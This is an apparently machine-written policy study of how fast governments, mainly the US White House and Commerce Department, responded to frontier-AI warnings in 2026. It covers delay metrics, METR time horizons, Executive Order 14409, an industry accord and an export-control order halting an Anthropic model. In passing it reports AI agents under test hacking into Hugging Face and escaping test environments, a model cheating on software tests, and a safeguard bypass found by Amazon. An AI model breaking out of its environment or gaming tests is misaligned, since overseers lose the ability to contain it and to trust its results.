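# How fast governments respond to warnings about frontier AI, and how the delay could be shortened

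## What counts as a warning, a response and a delay?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt about the AI industry, puts Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in this class. A model drops out of the class when newer ones overtake it, which can happen within a year. The people who build and test these models publish warnings about them, and governments respond to some warnings within days and to others after years. Measuring that delay requires defining when it starts and when it ends, and neither is obvious.

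### What starts the clock

A warning is a published or official statement, evaluation or incident report to the effect that an AI system poses, or may soon pose, serious harm. Most warnings take one of four forms:

- **A developer's own safety report.** Developers often publish one with a new model, under the name "system card", and give the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. The developer knows the model better than anyone and also sells it.
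- **A government institute's evaluation.** A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model and reports what it found.
- **An expert paper or open letter.** Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that AI systems able to do AI research could squeeze years of progress into months. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.
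- **An incident disclosure.** Somebody reports a thing that has already happened. Chan and colleagues recount one case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under test hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Independent evaluators fall somewhere between the developer and the government institute. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR (2026) disclosed in its June 2026 summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Anthropic held redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An official who receives such a warning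 gets the conclusions without most of the key evidence for them, and may need time to obtain it.

The form of a warning also determines what a government could do on the day it arrives. An incident disclosure names a model and a victim. Chan and colleagues describe a possibility, call it uncertain, and ask for reporting duties and preparations, but they don't identify a particular model that could be switched off. A government that has done nothing six months after such a paper may be slow, or it may reasonably want more evidence. Delays counted from general warnings are therefore long, and they are weak evidence that a government was slow. It is probably fairer to count from the first warning that identifies the model or ability at issue or, if that warning was confidential, from the day the authorities received it.

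### What stops the clock

The table ranks seven ways a government can respond to a warning, from weakest to strongest. The dates in the last column are invented, and show when an imaginary country that receives a warning on day 0 takes each step.

| Government act | What it requires of a developer | Day (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Nothing | 2 |
| Inquiry | Answers to questions, while the model keeps running | 20 |
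| Voluntary agreement | A promise that no court will enforce | 75 |
| Order | Obedience, from the date in the order | 90 |
| Statute passed | Nothing yet, though a prudent company starts preparing | 300 |
| Statute in force | Obedience, by every developer in scope | 480 |
| First enforcement | A penalty or a forced change for one that broke the law | 700 |

A statute ranks above an order because it applies to every developer it covers and stays in force after the officials who wrote it have left, even though an order can stop a model the same day and a newly passed statute has no force until its start date. For studying speed, it is more useful to separate binding measures (orders, rules and statutes that a developer must obey) from all other responses.

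In the imaginary country, a minister can truthfully claim to have responded in two days. A critic can reply that nothing bound the developer for 90 days, and a lawyer can add that nobody tested the statute until day 700. The response delay is the time from a warning to a specified government act, so it can't be measured until someone specifies the act. Comparisons between countries can easily mislead if they use different acts. If we measure one government's delay up to its statement and an equally quick government's delay up to its statute taking effect, the first looks 240 times faster.

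### Where the days go

Between a dangerous event and a government order there are six stages:

1. **Discovery:** someone notices what the model did or can do.
2. **Notification:** the developer tells the authorities. The time it has, or takes, for this is the notification period.
3. **Assessment:** officials work out whether the report is right and how serious the danger is.
4. **Decision:** a person with the authority to act chooses what to do.
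5. **Legal authority:** the government identifies a power that permits the act, or has the legislature create one.
6. **Execution:** the order reaches the developer and the model stops, or runs under restrictions.

In an invented example, a model does something dangerous on day 0. Its developer takes 10 days to discover this and 15 more to notify the government. Officials take 7 days to assess the report and decide on an order, and 1 more to carry it out. If a statute already allows the order, the total is 33 days. If the legislature must first pass a law, and does so in 180 days, the total is 213 days.

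Now suppose a new rule cuts notification from 15 days to 2.

| | Notification in 15 days | Notification in 2 days | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power already exists | 33 days | 20 days | 39% |
| A law must first pass | 213 days | 200 days | 6% |

The rule saves 13 days in every row, but those days make little difference where the government lacks the legal power to act. A pre-legislated power (a legal power enacted before an emergency and left unused until a stated condition is met) removes 180 days, however slowly the developer reports. Once that power exists, notification is the largest remaining part of the delay. If notification is then cut to 2 days, discovery makes up half of what is left.

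Adding up the stages assumes that each one waits for the one before it, but legislators can draft a law while officials are still assessing the warning. A developer that must report within 2 days may send incomplete information, and officials would then lose some of the time saved on notification to a longer assessment. The 180-day figure also assumes that the legislature passes the law, which some legislatures would never do.

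The response delay starts at the warning, so it leaves out the time before anyone outside the company knew of the danger. In this example, the warning reaches the government on day 25, and the delay until the order is 8 days with the power and 188 without it. Faster notification ends the danger 13 days sooner but changes neither figure.

### Why law tends to arrive late

Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the fact that law changes more slowly than technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this leaves legislators to choose between regulating before they have the facts and doing nothing. Careful drafting only partly helps. In the article's example, the drafters of the US Copyright Act of 1976 aimed for technology-neutral language but did not foresee the disputes that home video recorders and digital streaming would bring. The article also argues that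 statutes aimed at one new technology often forbid what general law already forbids, and are likely to do harm. If that is right, waiting for some of the 180 days in the example protects the public from a bad law.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) is more optimistic about the law's ability to keep up, since legislatures can amend statutes and courts can reinterpret them. If a government's lawyers find an adequate power in an existing statute, the government can respond without going to the legislature. But the paper acknowledges that AI systems very different from today's would bring back the pacing problem, because legal responses often come after the event.

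The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *The Moral Check* (2026) applies this Collingridge dilemma to frontier AI and treats it as part of the pacing problem. It seems better to keep the two ideas separate, because they give different advice. The pacing problem alone suggests that governments should act faster, while Collingridge's dilemma implies that they would then act on less knowledge, so cutting days from assessment is likely to cause mistakes. His own remedy was to take small, reversible steps and learn quickly from each.

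With frontier AI, the period when governments can act easily may be short. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are four months behind the best closed ones. Once comparable models are on private computers, an order to the original developer can no longer make the ability unavailable.

The proposed answer is to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Legislators would write the law early, and officials would decide later whether to use it. This only partly solves Collingridge's problem, because someone still has to write the trigger, the condition that must be met before officials may use the power, without having seen the emergency it is for.

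### Turning delay into doublings

A delay of 200 days matters more if the technology changes a great deal in 200 days. A simple conversion puts a number on this:

n = delay / doubling time

If a measure of AI ability doubles n times during the delay, it grows by a factor of 2ⁿ.

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly by paying professionals to attempt them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works alone.

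If the horizon doubles about every four months, it grows eightfold during a one-year delay, which spans three doublings. If models could manage one-hour tasks when the warning came out, their successors would manage eight-hour tasks by the time the government acted. In the invented example, 33 days is about a quarter of a doubling and lengthens the horizon by a fifth, while 213 days is 1.7 doublings and more than triples it.

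The four-month figure is a rounded one. In January 2026, with the release of Time Horizon 1.1, the expanded version of its test, METR (2026) gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend starts:

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17 times |

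Four months is close to the middle row, for which METR's confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, also gives four months. The choice of starting year evidently matters more than the statistical error. Depending on that choice, a year's delay could mean a factor below four or a factor of seventeen.

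Newer models are reaching the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its January set of tasks, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*).

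Critics also doubt that the tasks are representative. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, faults the contrived tasks and the small, unrepresentative group of people who set the human times. METR concedes much of this, describing its tasks as cleaner than real work and mostly limited to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. The outlet also reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful.

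Data from inside the laboratories bear on the formula more directly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Even after his upward adjustment, the OpenAI figure is 33 times shorter than an extrapolation from METR's chart. A constant gap would not affect n, because a horizon 33 times shorter can double just as often. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. This does affect n, because a longer doubling time means fewer doublings per year of delay. Growth has not stopped, though, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

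Other evidence suggests that the doubling time may be shrinking. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own capability index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who say that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. When the doubling time changes during a delay, one has to add the doublings from each period. Six months at a four-month doubling time and six more at a two-month doubling time make 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 doublings, or a factor of about 23, compared with eight if the doubling time had stayed at four months.

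None of this shows how task length relates to harm. A model can acquire a dangerous skill in a single release, or get eight times better at long software tasks without improving at biology.

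## How quickly did governments answer published warnings in 2026?

Four prominent warnings about frontier AI came out between April and September 2026. A White House measure followed each one, between one day and eight weeks later, but none of the measures required developers to do anything. In at least two cases, work on the measure had begun before the warning appeared.

The table pairs each warning with the next White House measure aimed at frontier developers, without assuming that the first caused the second.

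| Warning | Next White House measure | Days between | When work on the measure began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced 7 April and tested by the UK government that month | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | 56 | Before 21 May, amid months of debate |
| Open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Evaluation framework, 4 August | 4 to 34 | June |
| Dario Amodei's essay, 12 September | White House accord, 29 September | 17 | The week before the signing |
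| Paper by Chan and colleagues, 28 September | White House accord, 29 September | 1 | The week before the signing |

### A British test of an American model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the British government published the results of its own tests of the model's hacking ability the same month. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

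A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. The institute's main range has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The institute noted that its staff had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network, that the ranges had no human defenders, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with more money might achieve more with it.

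In its warning, the institute urged organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to a certification scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. It did not ask Anthropic to withhold the model or ministers to legislate, so the number of days until a British order would not measure how quickly the government responded to the warning.

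The evaluation was also an official act, and it was quick. This was partly because the institute had early access to the model, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains, and had been running the same cyber tests since 2023. It could therefore do some of the assessment before the public knew the model existed. Counting from 7 April leaves out this work and makes the institute look faster than it was, though the public did get its answer sooner.

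The institute's estimates of how fast AI cyber ability was growing soon went out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The institute later found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. On the February trend alone, ability would grow by about 30% in the 56 days between the Mythos announcement and the American executive order, and by nearly 80% in the 119 days before companies discussed the framework that the order called for.

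### The order that Trump dropped and then signed

It is hard to establish how much of the American response was due to Mythos. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits the release of Mythos, along with OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber, with reshaping the administration's approach to AI. But it also describes months of reported debate between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials worried about stifling innovation. Eight weeks is barely long enough to count as "months", so some of that debate may well predate the model. Mythos most likely strengthened one side of an existing argument.

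The administration had a text ready by 21 May, 44 days after the announcement, and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch the president sign it, but Donald Trump cancelled the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump himself cited the American lead over China, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

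He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Political objections to a text that officials had already written took up the 12 days in between, about a fifth of the whole delay. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the May draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model before wider release. The final order gives it 30, a concession to the objectors. If a proper examination needs 90 days, losing 60 of them matters much more than the 12-day delay. Neither version was compulsory, although some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve drugs before they can be sold.

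### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The order's commands fall on federal agencies. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 30 days to strengthen the defences of government networks and to set up a clearinghouse, a body in which officials and companies pool their knowledge of software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. They had 60 days to build two things that concern developers directly:

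- **A classified benchmark.** This is a secret set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides which models are above it, after consulting other officials.
- **A voluntary framework.** A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

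A developer can ignore all of this without breaking any rule in the order. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government over it, so a citizen could not go to court if an agency missed a deadline.

If developers do take part, the scheme could shorten the response to a warning considerably, because officials would examine a dangerous model before its first limited release, much as the British institute did with Mythos Preview, instead of waiting for a public alarm. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways this could fail: major developers may decline to join, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the danger. It also notes that the order relies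 on existing funds. An official who finds something alarming on day 20 could not use the order to stop the release on day 30. That would require some other authority, such as the one the administration used in June when it required Anthropic to suspend access to another model.

The checking arrangements have critics too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. It acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because these centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities. The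 addition seems worthwhile, at least if the assessors start work before the 30-day period begins.

### A framework that the public can't read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 4 August the White House discussed the finished framework with a group of leading companies, which agreed to it. The administration said it didn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers state-of-the-art closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that pose national-security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told her that the government hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

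Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mixed group of officials reviews them. During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment, with limits on access even for the developer's own employees. If so, the review restricts internal use, which rules about public release usually don't cover. Developers use their newest models internally before anyone else can, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working inside OpenAI. But because companies submit models so late, they may already have used them for months before the government first sees them.

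The framework appears to exempt models that anyone can download, including the Chinese releases that worry the US government most. A voluntary American review would probably not have covered those releases anyway.

The framework can't have been a reply to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, although it followed soon after the letter came out in July. On 2 June, Trump had already set a deadline that required officials to produce something by the start of August.

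Groups that rarely agree objected to the secrecy of the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, was backed by 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that keeping the framework private favours the large companies that have seen it, leaves smaller laboratories guessing, and deprives Congress of a text to work from while it drafts its own rules. The last objection bears on speed, because legislators can't easily turn the parts that work into law if they can't read the framework.

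### Two warnings in September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

The paper by Chan and colleagues followed on 28 September. It warns of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI speeds up research on the next. The warning depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress accelerates for as long as r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because discoveries then get harder faster than the workforce grows. The paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

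The paper's most striking forecast, based on these figures, is that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This holds only if AI has first automated AI research completely, r remains at the estimated level, and no other bottleneck appears. The last condition is demanding because large training runs can take three months or more. Limited evidence also suggests that software alone can't produce the explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody knows yet whether they do. Months-long research projects may be automated by mid-2028, according to the paper, which describes the extrapolations behind that date as tentative.

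It asks policymakers for three things:

1. **Visibility.** Governments should consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI performs and how fast it is progressing, and to let independent parties evaluate models before internal use.
2. **Ways to steer and constrain.** These could include safety conditions for further development, and options to pause particular research workloads in data centres.
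3. **Preparation.** Governments should consider writing emergency plans in advance, including for a loss of control over AI systems.

The paper acknowledges that such powers could be abused, for instance by a government that slows every company except a favoured one.

### The accord of 29 September

One day later, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the rest of the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so this is the document that commentators call the Joint Commitment.

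The agreement has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

| Layer | What the company promises | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and keep it from hacking other systems | The staff who run the controls |
| 2 | A review of whether those controls work | An internal team |
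| 3 | An independent assessment of the same question | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| 4 | Oversight of the other three, and repair of any faults | A committee of the company's board |

The auditors and internal teams report to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers sends their findings to the government. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The executive order he signed the same day is binding on federal agencies and directs them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

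The accord can't have been an answer to the paper. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports from a source that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact during a state dinner the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) retells the story in more detail. Zuckerberg sat beside Mike Johnson, the House speaker, and discussed concerns about AI regulation with him. Zuckerberg then approached Nvidia's Jensen Huang about a set of shared principles and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped recruit signatories. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, also names Zuckerberg as the reported author. The accord's content is further evidence, because the paper's first request was for companies to report on the automation of their research and the accord never mentions that subject.

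Amodei's essay is a better candidate, since it came out before the dinner and he signed the accord. The outside evaluator in the third layer resembles his first step, but the signatories didn't promise to embed anyone in their laboratories or to coordinate on pace. Recent incidents may have mattered more, since the promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments during testing. The published accounts don't show which of these influenced Zuckerberg most, and a wish to avoid regulation would explain the accord just as well.

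The text went from a dinner conversation to a signature in less than a week because six companies only had to accept promises that one of them had drafted. They didn't have to agree on a penalty, a regulator, or what would count as a breach.

### Why the administration prefers promises

Trump's case for voluntary measures rests on competition. Executive Order 14409 opens by attributing American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the September signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

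The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues for the approach more fully. It says that a voluntary standard can change as quickly as the models do, that companies can pick a competent auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that audits may find a faulty process before it hurts anybody. Cato, a libertarian think tank, adds that the promises may have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that broke a public promise.

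This route would probably be slow. The commission would have to show that a company broke its commitments, and the accord requires "robust" controls without saying who decides what is robust. Cato raises this problem and notes that the accord lists no sanctions and does not bind laboratories that emerge later. It is more worried about arbitrary enforcement than weak enforcement, because officials with no written limits could punish a company with little justification.

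Three critics of the evaluation framework differed in the same way over how much the government should demand, but all objected to keeping those demands secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, saw the closed meetings as the start of a "de facto licensing regime" that would probably be more burdensome than President Biden's policy. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that outsiders could question its decisions.

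Thierer's suspicion has some basis. A company that saw the government suspend a competitor's model in June has good reason to volunteer for review in August. Voluntary cooperation may then work as fast as a legal duty would, but it depends on the threat of suspension, and a company can't tell in advance what would lead to one.

The accord's signatories thought that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the text. The midterm elections of 3 November made that more likely by giving Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. By 1 December, 64 days after the intelligence explosion paper, more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November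 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response, but it can't order a company to do anything. The roundup also reports that Trahan was reworking her bill to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Those duties would come close to the intelligence explosion paper's first request, but her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

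## How did Washington halt a model three days after its launch?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, which it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The order came about a day after officials reportedly first heard of a problem, and unlike the White House measures of that year, it was binding. The department was quick partly because it relied on an existing export law, but lawyers doubt that this law covers the use of an AI model over the internet.

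### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic gave it strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their software.

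The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to someone in the administration about it by phone on the Thursday.

The two sides describe the next day differently. The table takes its times from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

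| 12 June, Eastern time | Event | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without details of the threat | A source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

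Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later gave a third version. He said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model back (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). This fits the other times only if he was counting from a refusal after about 3:20 p.m., not from 2:30, when the 90 minutes ran out.

On any of these accounts, the binding order came about a day after Amazon's warning. After Mythos Preview was announced, the White House had taken 56 days to produce a voluntary scheme. But Amazon's warning was easier to act on than most, because it identified one model and one fault, and officials trusted Amazon. Anthropic's own notification period didn't matter, because someone else had found and reported the problem.

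The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access to both models too, although the order did not forbid them to use either.

### How a letter can stop a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. The order depended on four features of this system:

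1. **Information can be an export.** The regulations cover goods and software, and also "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.
2. **An export need not cross a border.** If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export".
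3. **BIS can require a licence by letter.** It notifies a single company, in private, that it now needs a licence for exports that it could previously make freely. The usual name for this is an "is informed" letter.
4. **The company must stop until it has the licence.** Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply.

Federal agencies normally publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments before the rule takes effect. BIS can avoid that delay by sending an "is informed" letter, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Existing regulations already authorize these letters, so BIS doesn't need to make a new rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters also don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence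 applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the letters often precede a broader public restriction and that the breadth of the order to Anthropic was unprecedented.

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, which the government did not publish. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1),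 which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Congress and BIS had therefore written this power before the emergency, though with a different kind of emergency in mind. In the invented example that opened this study, a missing legal power caused a 180-day delay. Here the power already existed, so the government avoided that delay, as long as nobody successfully challenged the power in court.

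### Is using a model an export?

Users of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this access a release of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

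Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this authority. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law.

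Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that foreign laboratories may be able to copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If they can, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that source code can also be reconstructed from object code, and the regulations still don't treat object code as a release.

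The other reply is Rozenshtein's suggestion that the models' answers might themselves be "technology" if they contain information necessary for building a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This avoids the question of release, because users receive the answers. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't name any controlled item that their answers would help build.

The order's geographic scope also fits Section 744.22 poorly. The section covers military intelligence in a list of countries, but the order also applied to people elsewhere, such as a lawyer in Canada. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous uses one by one. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports another possible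 reason, from one unnamed source, which is that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. That suspicion would fit Section 744.22 far better than a fault in Fable 5 does. However, Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report.

Other laws don't seem to offer a better basis. The Treasury already uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay finds those powers an even weaker basis, because the statute behind them exempts "informational materials".

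Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers. The controls ended a week later with the case still pending. Anthropic had obeyed the order the evening it was issued, so nobody knows what would have happened if a developer had refused and asked a judge for an injunction. The government's legal authority looks plausible enough to frighten a company into complying, but too doubtful for the government to rely on if a company challenges the order in court.

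### How serious was the problem?

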